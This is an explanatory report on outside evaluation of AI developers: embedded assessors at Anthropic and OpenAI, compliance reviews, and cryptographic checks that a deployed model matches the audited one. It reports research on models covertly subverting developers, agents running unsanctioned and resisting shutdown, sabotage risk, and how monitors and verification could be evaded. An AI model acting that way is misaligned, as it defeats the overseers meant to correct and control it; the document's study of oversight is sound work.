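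The redactions did not stop METR from disagreeing with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also found that the public risk report understated the acceleration under way. An evaluator that depended on its host's approval would have found it much harder to publish these findings.

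This work was not part of the October arrangement. McCandlish described it as separate from the embedded evaluators promised in September, and it began a month before that promise. Its terms also favoured the company more, since Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just a few categories. METR's reporting under the October terms will show whether they work better. A description of what is speeding up research is not obviously customer data, legal advice or architecture, so if Anthropic redacts the same kind of evidence from a future report, the permitted categories are broader than they appear.

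### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI divided its work among four assessors and gave each a defined task.

Six people from Apollo Research are working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Apollo will test four claims, which Mowshowitz reproduces from OpenAI's announcement: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Setting out claims beforehand is good practice because readers can later see which ones Apollo confirmed, rejected or could not assess. The third claim is especially hard to confirm because that would require records of nearly all internal use, though a single recorded case would disprove it.

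OpenAI says that it and METR "intend" for METR to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI selects the run, but METR would set its own priorities and design its own searches within it. METR would have access to checkpoints, samples of the model's behaviour and the monitoring records for that run. OpenAI describes a second assessment, of its monitoring, as preliminarily agreed. Mother Jones reports that a footnote describes the scope as "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

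Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models late in their training, according to ITPro. It will have access only to models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make the models safer, but a contractor that helps debug a training run is poorly placed to judge it afterwards.

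### The terms side by side

In the table, "not stated" means the accounts discussed here omit the detail. Apollo's terms are the most detailed of the four in the last column.

| Clause | Hugging Face investigation | Pilot at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic, October terms | OpenAI's November agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One incident | The system that monitors OpenAI's agents | Risks, incidents and safety practices | A set task for each assessor |
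| Team | Three people | Two people | Six people | Apollo: six; others not stated |
| Duration | Six days on site | Three weeks | Not stated | Apollo: four months; others not stated |
| Systems open | Not stated in detail | Code, documentation, monitor settings | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can use | Selected models, checkpoints, data and records, depending on the task |
| Systems closed | Not stated | Not stated | Customer data, privileged information, architecture; accounts differ on whether METR may see them | Apollo: what OpenAI withholds for feasibility, security or intellectual property; Transluce: anything not approved in advance |
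| Contact with staff | Not stated | About a dozen interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo: approved staff, others once OpenAI is involved; Transluce: approved researchers |
| Internal messages | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No access to Slack, according to Von Arx |
| Publication | Public report | Broad summary only | No company veto | Apollo: two reports; Goodfire: findings as work proceeds; others not stated in detail |
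| Redaction | Not stated | Sensitive information | Narrow categories | Confidential information; for Apollo, not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to say that something was removed | Not stated | No | Yes, and to dispute it | Apollo: yes, and to explain the effect; others not stated |

OpenAI's terms improved between August and November. The two researchers in the pilot could not disclose a redaction, while Apollo can explain how one affects its conclusions. Apollo also has months to do its work, whereas the Hugging Face investigators had days. OpenAI's terms differ from Anthropic's mainly in who sets the limits of the inquiry. METR's team at Anthropic starts with broad access, minus some exclusions, while assessors at OpenAI start with a task and receive what OpenAI agrees they need for it.

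Each approach has a drawback. Krell's objection that six people will be overwhelmed by documents applies to Anthropic's scheme, and a narrow task is one way to address it. Apollo may well learn more about subversion in four months than a team with a wider brief would. But if the company defines the task, there may be nobody looking for dangers the company has missed. OpenAI wrote that its access would help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". METR's freedom to choose its own searches within a training run makes this plausible for that run.

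### Company attestation

Under an unusual rule in its agreement, Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for two days during a training run because it was slowing the work. Apollo then has three possible routes:

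1. It looks for independent evidence. If the monitoring records show a gap of two days, Apollo can publish the finding, subject to redaction, without needing OpenAI's confirmation.
2. It asks OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI formally confirms the gap, Apollo can publish it on that basis.
3. OpenAI declines, and the records are missing or closed to Apollo. Apollo can then write that it asked for an attestation about the monitoring of that run, that OpenAI declined, and that it cannot conclude that the monitor ran throughout. It cannot publish what the engineer said.

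The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story, and a published error would be unfair to the company. A formal statement is also more useful than a casual one, because OpenAI could not easily take it back if the facts proved different.

But the rule gives OpenAI considerable control over testimony, which is often most valuable when no record exists. Asking for an attestation may also expose the source. If only four people knew about the monitor, OpenAI can guess who talked. Apollo could reduce this risk by asking for attestations on many routine points, so that a sensitive request does not stand out. A deadline for OpenAI's answer would also help, because an attestation still pending when the report is due has much the same effect as a refusal.

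According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI describes the procedure more simply, as a way of getting statements about things assessors have learned informally.

### The October dismissals

Protecting sources was a current issue at OpenAI, which in October had dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

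Two of the three say they were dismissed because of their contact with evaluators, while OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. After their dismissal, the three also said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators.

Both accounts of the dismissals could be partly true. An employee who works with outside evaluators has to give them information, so a dispute over whether he gave too much is about the limits of his job. To settle it, an outsider would need to see the rule in force at the time and the messages in question, and to know how OpenAI had treated similar breaches that did not involve evaluators. The November terms fell short of what Altman had said, which supports the three employees' worry but does not show why OpenAI dismissed them.

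The effect on other staff is the same whoever is right. An engineer deciding whether to mention a problem to an assessor in November would know that colleagues had lost their jobs in a dispute of this kind. Whatever her legal protection, a written list of what she may discuss would give her more confidence than a general assurance. Apollo's terms instead list people, and an employee who is not on the list cannot raise a problem in confidence.

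### Whether the September pledges were kept

In September, Altman promised "employee-like access". By November, OpenAI was offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which falls short even on the narrow reading of his promise. An OpenAI researcher can speak to a colleague without first involving the company, but Von Arx told NPR that none of the assessors can use the company's Slack, where staff message one another. She compared this to being an "employee" who may discuss company information only with approved coworkers. By her reading, only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. However, OpenAI's announcement lists discussions with researchers and engineers among the resources that assessors may receive, depending on the task.

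Korbak called the September wording "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He distinguished auditors with real employee-level access from people "hired to do a specific job", which is a fair description of the November agreements. Mowshowitz reaches a similar verdict but is glad the programme exists, since OpenAI started it voluntarily and the partners are credible. He hopes it will lead to OpenAI keeping the fuller promise.

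OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that it will share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The sources support much of what Ahmad claims, particularly for METR and Apollo. OpenAI is right about the lack of standards, but this is a weak excuse because METR's proposed terms and Anthropic's arrangement had both been public for a month, and Altman's own promise had used employees as the standard. OpenAI also called the agreements a first phase. Its promise to deepen them would be easier to check if it published a date for the next phase and a list of the access it will add.

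Anthropic did better by the same test. Within five weeks of Amodei's essay, METR had its access and the company had given up any veto over the findings. But the pledge is only partly fulfilled. Only one evaluator has this access. It has six people, and Anthropic selected it. The evaluators' open letter of September allowed for the exclusion of customer data, but the exclusions in this arrangement go further. As of 15 October, the public did not know how the redaction clause would work in practice. Reuters reports that METR has promised its report will "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations", which will let readers compare the arrangement with the announcement.

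### Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI

The White House Accord does not commit its other four signatories to embedding anyone.

Google and Meta have gone further than pre-release testing by taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. It designed the exercise to examine companies rather than single models, and to be repeated at intervals without waiting for a release.

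The exercise shares embedding's main advantage, which is that it covers models the public has not seen and how the company uses them. But METR relied on information from the participants and needed their approval to disclose any that was not public. Google and Meta could improve the exercise by letting METR's staff interview employees privately and by adopting the redaction terms that Anthropic has accepted.

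## Reviewing a company against its own safety rules

By May 2025, 12 companies had published a safety framework, but outsiders, and even many employees, often could not tell whether a company followed its own. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) argues that independent reviewers should check this, as they already check compliance in banking, aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had by then promised to commission such reviews. Homewood and colleagues found no practical guidance on how to carry one out, so they set out the options.

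### Turning a promise into a criterion

Many commitments in a safety framework are too general to check as they stand. A reviewer can grade them as written with little effort, but two reviewers may reach different grades. Homewood and colleagues describe two ways to make the commitments more specific.

A control framework starts with an objective, such as keeping the argument for a model's safety accurate after release, and lists the measures that should achieve it. The company might name two employees to watch for new evidence and hold a meeting after each release. The reviewer then checks whether each measure is in place.

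A process maturity framework uses five levels to grade how well the company carries out an activity. For forecasting dangerous capabilities, level one means little or no forecasting. Level three, often the target, means a fully described process that feeds into management decisions. The framework suits ongoing work but is expensive to set up.

Neither method is useful for a commitment that a company cannot break. Anthropic's 2025 framework stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input", so Anthropic complies whether or not it asks anyone. Homewood and colleagues propose replacing such clauses with conditions that trigger a consultation.

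An invented example illustrates the rest of the procedure. A developer's framework requires a dangerous-capability test on every checkpoint. The reviewer first decides that the developer has complied if it ran the full set of tests on that exact checkpoint and saved the result within seven days. The developer saved 120 checkpoints during the period under review, so the rule applied 120 times.

### Evidence for each event

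Before opening any files, the reviewer should decide what evidence would show compliance, because they may otherwise be tempted to accept whatever the company has. Homewood and colleagues sort the possible sources of evidence into four kinds.

| Kind of source | In the invented example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The written rule; a chart of who is responsible | The company meant to run the tests |
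| Procedural | Test instructions; approval messages | It had a way to run them |
| Operational | Interviews; watching the test team at work | Staff follow the instructions, or work around them |
| Technical | System logs; saved test results | A test ran on a particular checkpoint |

Only the technical sources show directly that a test took place. But a reviewer might learn from an interview, and not from a log, that a manager ignored a bad result. In the least ambitious review that Homewood and colleagues describe, the reviewer uses only structural sources and the company announces that a review has taken place. In the example, that announcement would be almost no evidence about the 120 tests.

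Employees may hold back in interviews because they fear retaliation, want to protect their pay, or are unsure what their confidentiality agreements allow. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews and a clear explanation of those agreements. They also cite research in which employees told reviewers about problems they had not raised with senior managers.

### What a sample of 30 can miss

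Suppose the reviewer has time to examine 30 of the 120 checkpoints closely and picks them at random. If the developer skipped k tests, the chance that the sample includes none of the skipped ones is

C(120 − k, 30) / C(120, 30),

where C(n, 30) is the number of ways to choose 30 items from n.

| Tests skipped, of 120 | Chance that the sample of 30 misses all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 42% |
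| 6 | 17% |
| 12 | 2.6% |

A clean sample is therefore strong evidence against widespread neglect, but it could easily miss a few lapses. It rules out ten or more skipped tests with 95% confidence. If only three tests were skipped, the reviewer would need to examine 76 checkpoints to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

A computer can quickly check whether all 120 checkpoints have a saved result, so the reviewer can reserve sampling for slower work, such as reading the records to see whether each test was complete. The reviewer should choose the sample and keep it private until they have the records, because the company could otherwise tidy up just those 30 files. The reviewer should also examine any checkpoint the company released, even if it falls outside the sample.

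### Where the list comes from

These figures assume that the list contains all 120 checkpoints. If the developer leaves out the 12 it did not test, the list has 108 entries, and even a reviewer who examines every one will find that all of them were tested. This can happen without anyone lying, for example if an engineer produces the list from the testing software, which has no record of untested checkpoints.

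The reviewer therefore needs a list from a source that the company cannot edit and that exists whether or not the test was run. A cloud provider's records of stored files would work, and so would a storage log that nobody at the company can alter afterwards. If the developer owns its data centres, the reviewer can compare the total computing time used with the time used by the listed training runs, and ask about any difference.

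Anthropic has disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A reviewer who sampled the filters' logs would have found nothing wrong, because the unfiltered conversations were not in them. To find the gap, the reviewer would have needed a list of every way people could reach the models.

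After discovering the gap, Anthropic used one of its models to screen every message people had sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, most of them from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 that came from neither source, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Screening every message was a better response than sampling, but the result depends on how well the model recognised dangerous content.

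### Limited and reasonable assurance

The level of assurance in a reviewer's opinion determines how far readers can rely on it. ISAE 3000, the international standard accountants use for examinations other than audits and reviews of past financial accounts, defines two levels.

For reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and then gives an opinion in positive form. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work and accepts a higher risk, though the result must still be meaningful to the people who use it. The conclusion states only whether anything came to light that suggests a material error. Neither level is a guarantee, and the standard attaches no percentage to either. In the invented example, the two conclusions might read:

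A limited assurance conclusion would read, "Based on the work we performed, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company failed, in any material respect, to test its checkpoints as its framework requires." A reasonable assurance conclusion would read, "In our opinion, the company tested its checkpoints, in all material respects, as its framework requires."

A sample of 30 checkpoints with no problems and a few interviews might support a conclusion with limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer would probably want an independent list of checkpoints, a check of all 120, and some evidence that nobody had altered the logs. Homewood and colleagues call their proposal a review partly because audits typically give more assurance than reviews.

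### Grading departures and checking repairs

Now suppose the sample of 30 contains two untested checkpoints, one that an engineer deleted within an hour and one that the company released to customers. A pass/fail scale treats the two alike, so the reviewer should also grade each departure by its possible consequences. Two untested checkpoints in 30 also suggest about eight in the full 120, which is reason enough to examine the rest before writing the opinion. The opinion would state the exceptions and say that the company had released one of the untested checkpoints.

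Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could then delay certain actions, such as a release, until it complies in key areas. They also suggest a review every 12 months, but that alone could leave a repair unchecked for most of a year. If the company changes its software so that training stops until a test result arrives, the reviewer should examine checkpoints saved since the change and ask an engineer to try to continue a training run without a result, because reading the new policy cannot confirm the repair.

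### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The best-documented reviews so far have examined risk reports. A risk report is an argument, so the reviewers mainly asked whether its evidence supported its conclusion.

The practice began with a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether Anthropic's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one internal and one by METR. Anthropic (2025) says it showed METR all the redacted text and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. This is useful because it gives the public an outside opinion on passages it cannot read.

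METR answered a similar question about a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. Anthropic gave METR its unredacted sabotage risk report, including five passages withheld from the public, and a draft of its internal review. It also answered more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

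METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) is the clearest example of a reviewer accepting a company's conclusion but rejecting the case for it. It covers one chapter of Anthropic's February report, which claimed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field was very low. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important survey question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

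METR had the survey questions and a non-public supplement to the report, as well as its own measurements of the model. It objected to several features of the survey:

- The lowest probability on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought it was zero would have ticked the same box.
- The survey's title and introduction told employees that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead employees to understate what the model could do.
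- Anthropic contacted the five employees whose first answers pointed to a higher risk, but not those who had given reassuring ones. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on them, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

One of those five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) called this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic was expected to correct the passage, so METR published two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed the correction. It promised a further review if the final wording materially changed its opinion. Publishing both reviews let readers see the correction, although METR had assessed it before seeing the published text.

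METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but it probably would have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. A report can therefore have no "critical" issues and still contain a poor argument, because METR used that grade only for issues that made it significantly disagree with a key conclusion. METR found no critical issues, but wrote that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have called some issues critical.

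METR made no complaint about redactions, and Anthropic removed nothing from the review. Anthropic could veto publication, a power METR wanted to end. The report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. The work took about nine weeks, from 6 March to publication on 8 May.

### The August report and SecureBio's pilot

When METR reviewed the same chapter of Anthropic's August report, it had a private version of the whole report and extensive internal data. This time its main disagreement was over one of the company's own rules, the early-warning threshold that METR thought the July models might already have crossed. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that on her reading of the evidence and Anthropic's framework, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed by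 November.

METR says the review describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, so readers know where information is missing. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including of its compliance with its framework.

The wider assessment behind the review also supports METR's earlier doubts about surveys. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026). METR estimated that the pace of model improvement had about doubled. The figures measure different things, since faster work by individuals does not speed up every part of research equally, but the gap is large enough to show that staff impressions are a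 poor substitute for measuring progress directly.

SecureBio's pilot review covers the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic disclosed the 11 months without filters. To assess whether the evidence supports the company's account of that risk, SecureBio needs the non-public data behind Anthropic's judgement and answers to follow-up questions. It also needs the company's approval to publish any findings.

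The missing filters also show why a review of this chapter should look for what the company left out. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's February report had not treated the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed. A reviewer who checked only the arguments in the February report would have been unlikely to notice that they omitted a whole group of users.

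Anthropic also had its Mythos 5 model review part of the August report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The 24-minute review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticized the complete redaction of an incident that was among the most informative about how the company's models behave. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. The review alerted readers to the missing incident, although a developer's own model is not an independent reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, had the power to demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not done so when the August report came out.

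### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether AI agents working inside the companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission, and keep running once people tried to stop them. None of the companies' own frameworks included this question.

METR asked what the agents were able to do (means), whether they might attempt something harmful (motive), and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them (opportunity). It drew on its own tests of internal and public models, the companies' answers to its questions, published system cards and an earlier red-teaming exercise at Anthropic. METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents could plausibly have started such activity on a small scale, but could not have made it very hard to stop. It expected such activity to become substantially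 harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could decide which of their non-public information it included. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note.

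Each company could also leave the exercise without any public announcement at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. If the companies with the most to hide are the most likely to leave, the ones that remain will make the industry look safer than it is.

METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out claims it could not solidly defend is ordinary caution. Avoiding comparisons is a greater loss, because a customer or regulator deciding where to look first would want to know which company had the weakest safeguards.

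### When the rules themselves are weak

A company can comply fully with rules that protect nobody. If the dangerous-capability test in the invented example consisted of ten easy multiple-choice questions, the developer could run it on all 120 checkpoints, receive a reasonable-assurance opinion and still know almost nothing about what its models can do. A review might even make matters worse, because the public may take "complies with its safety framework" to mean "safe". Companies can also change the rules. In its August report, Anthropic narrowed the trigger for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" dangerous actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts.

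Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review from an adequacy review, which examines whether a framework and the way a company carries it out are good enough to control the risk. Their paper doesn't cover adequacy reviews. Keeping the two apart makes sense because a second reviewer can repeat a compliance check and should get the same answer, while a judgement of adequacy depends more on the reviewer's expertise and tolerance of risk.

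A review should state separately whether the company kept its rule and whether the rule is good enough, with evidence for each. A developer whose rule requires only a test of ten easy questions would then pass on compliance and fail on adequacy, and nobody could cite the pass as proof that the rule is adequate.

In the table, "not stated" means that the accounts discussed here omit the detail.

| Review | Did it judge compliance? | Did it judge adequacy? |
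|---|---|---|
| METR on Opus 4.6 and sabotage, March 2026 | Not as a separate question | Yes, of the argument about risk |
| METR on automated research, May 2026 | In part: whether the model had reached a threshold | Yes, of the evidence and of the threshold |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No | Yes, of the safeguards against agents acting without permission |
| METR on automated research, November 2026 | In part: whether models had crossed the early-warning threshold | Yes, of the company's judgement of risk |
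| SecureBio's pilot on chemical and biological weapons | Not stated | Not stated |

METR's two reviews of the chapter on automated research came closest to doing both. In May it agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research, which was the test Anthropic had applied. But it rated itself "uncertain" about whether the absence of full automation was sufficient to consider the risk low. METR argued that if AI carried out all the engineering and experiments while people only chose the direction, progress could still accelerate dramatically and bring the same dangers as full automation.

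Neither review checked whether Anthropic carried out the steps its framework requires, such as running each test on time and sending the results to the right people. METR had access to staff and internal records for the November review, so it could probably have checked some of those steps, but it would have needed a list of every time one was due.

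## Checking that the tested system is the one in use

An audit covers one version of a model with particular instructions and safeguards. The company can change any of these the next day, and its customers or staff may already be using something else. An accurate audit report can therefore describe a system that nobody uses.

### When the versions differ

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it released a different version of one model, Maverick, from the one it had submitted to LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote on chatbots' answers. The submitted version took second place, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) draws on more than 2,000 comparisons that LMArena published and reports that the submitted version wrote longer answers, with more formatting and frequent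 emoticons.

Meta had labelled the version "experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Users noticed the difference because the two versions had such distinct writing styles, but a weaker safeguard might not show in ordinary conversation.

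When an audited system differs from the one in use, the cause is often timing. METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3, and the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test GPT-5.5's final safeguards. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute's earlier work with Anthropic covered only older versions.

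### A hash of the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, produces a code of 64 characters. Changing a single weight in a model's file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same code.

An evaluator could hash the weights file in the environment where it runs its tests, then publish the hash with its report. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights. Later, anyone with access to the file in use can hash that file, and a match shows that the weights have not changed.

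The second step is the weak point, because the company could hand over the audited file while serving customers a different one. A hash also compares files, not behaviour. Companies often serve a quantised copy, with the weights rounded to save memory and computing time, and its hash will not match the original's even if the two behave much alike.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the quantised copy inside a protected environment, which then signs a statement linking the copy's hash to the original's. This proves where the copy came from, but not that it performs as well. In the paper's tests, a quantised Llama model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9% for the unquantised one, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in.

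A hash of the weights does not cover the safety filters or the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company gives a model before each conversation. The company would have to hash these separately. Someone might guess a short prompt and confirm the guess by hashing it, so the company should add a random secret string to the prompt before hashing it.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation addresses the weak point of a plain hash by showing which software a processor is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works:

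1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it.
3. The evaluator sends a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing this number and the hashes, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
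4. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software it trusts. If the source code is public and always compiles to identical files, the evaluator can work out the expected hashes itself.

If the software also hashes the weights as it loads them, the signed report can identify the model. The evaluator still has to trust the chip maker, whose lowest-level software is secret, and a flaw in the approved software could undo the guarantee. Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 chip protects against, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. This matters in an audit because a developer that runs its own data centre has physical access to the machines.

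Speed is a smaller obstacle. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a small Llama model on an H100 with and without the protection. The protected version produced about 3% fewer tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests and about 15% fewer with a single request. The model fitted on one chip, so these figures may not hold for a frontier model spread across many chips.

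### Testing inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected environment on a processor that encrypts its memory, so even the machine's operator cannot read it. Combined with attestation, it lets a company and an evaluator run a test without showing each other their secrets. In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, one side starts the enclave but gains no special power over it except to switch it off. Both sides then check the attestation. The company sends in its weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator sends in its questions and scoring code. The enclave runs the test only after both sides approve the code.

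Either side may also want to hide part of its code. The enclave allows this if the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a company's private model in August 2026. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts on harmful content. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. Besides keeping its weights secret, Google could also benefit because a good score is more credible if the company could not have trained on the questions.

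The pilot was modest. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) is dated July 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) shows that two later versions existed by July 2026. The test also ran on Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip maker to break the enclave's guarantees. The cloud provider is usually a third party, but here it also owned the model, so the evaluators had one fewer independent party to rely on.

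Even a perfect enclave test does not show that the company loaded the model it sells. Schnabl and colleagues address this with a system that records the audit result in a public log, together with hashes of the model and the test. When the company serves customers from another enclave, that enclave shuts down if its model's hash differs from the audited one. Each reply includes a signed statement linking it to the model and its audit result.

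The prototype ran a quantised Llama model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second at $0.12 on an unprotected graphics processor. Most of the slowdown came from the lack of a graphics processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a production version with one to have an overhead as low as five times.

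### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. To use one, the company first publishes a commitment to its weights, a code that ties it to those exact weights without disclosing them. With each reply, it then computes a proof that the committed model produced that reply to the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without trusting a chip maker.

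*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to whole test sets, so that a company could prove that a hidden model reached a stated score. But the test questions are public, so the company could have trained the model on them.

The main obstacle is the computing time needed to produce a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an early system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times per parameter per token of 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for zkLLM and 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds for Sable. At those rates, a proof covering 1,000 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters would take about 16 minutes with zkLLM and 15 to 24 seconds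 with Sable. Part of the gain comes from a faster graphics processor, and Sable does not yet hide the model's weights.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve, which does hide them, still takes 71 to 93 times as long per processor as a fast server takes to read the same prompt. The start-up Attestable has claimed a speed of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters, but noze found in August 2026 that outsiders could not repeat the test.

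Song proposes to save work by proving only a random sample of the computation. A cheating company's chance of escaping detection is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for clean tests, where p is now the share of the computation it cheats on and n is the number of pieces checked. With 20 pieces, a company that cheats on half the computation escapes about once in a million attempts, but one that cheats on 1% escapes 82% of the time. The real system checks 315 pieces at its strictest default because a dishonest company could generate proofs repeatedly until one passed. Even then, the default settings allow a company to skip just under half of the computation. They would catch a company that used a cheaper model for a whole reply, which is the more likely fraud. Proving a reply from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and Song has not yet fully proved that the version used keeps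 the secrets hidden.

### Comparing answers from outside

The techniques so far need the company's cooperation. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a check that a customer can run alone. The customer sends the same prompts to a reference copy of the model and to the live service, several times each because the answers vary at random. A statistical test then asks whether both sets of answers come from one distribution. It uses this measure of distance:

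distance = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service)

S is the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two reference answers agree at 20 positions on average, two service answers at 22, and a reference answer and a service answer at 15. The distance is then 20 + 22 − (2 × 15) = 12. If the same model wrote both sets, the distance should be close to zero.

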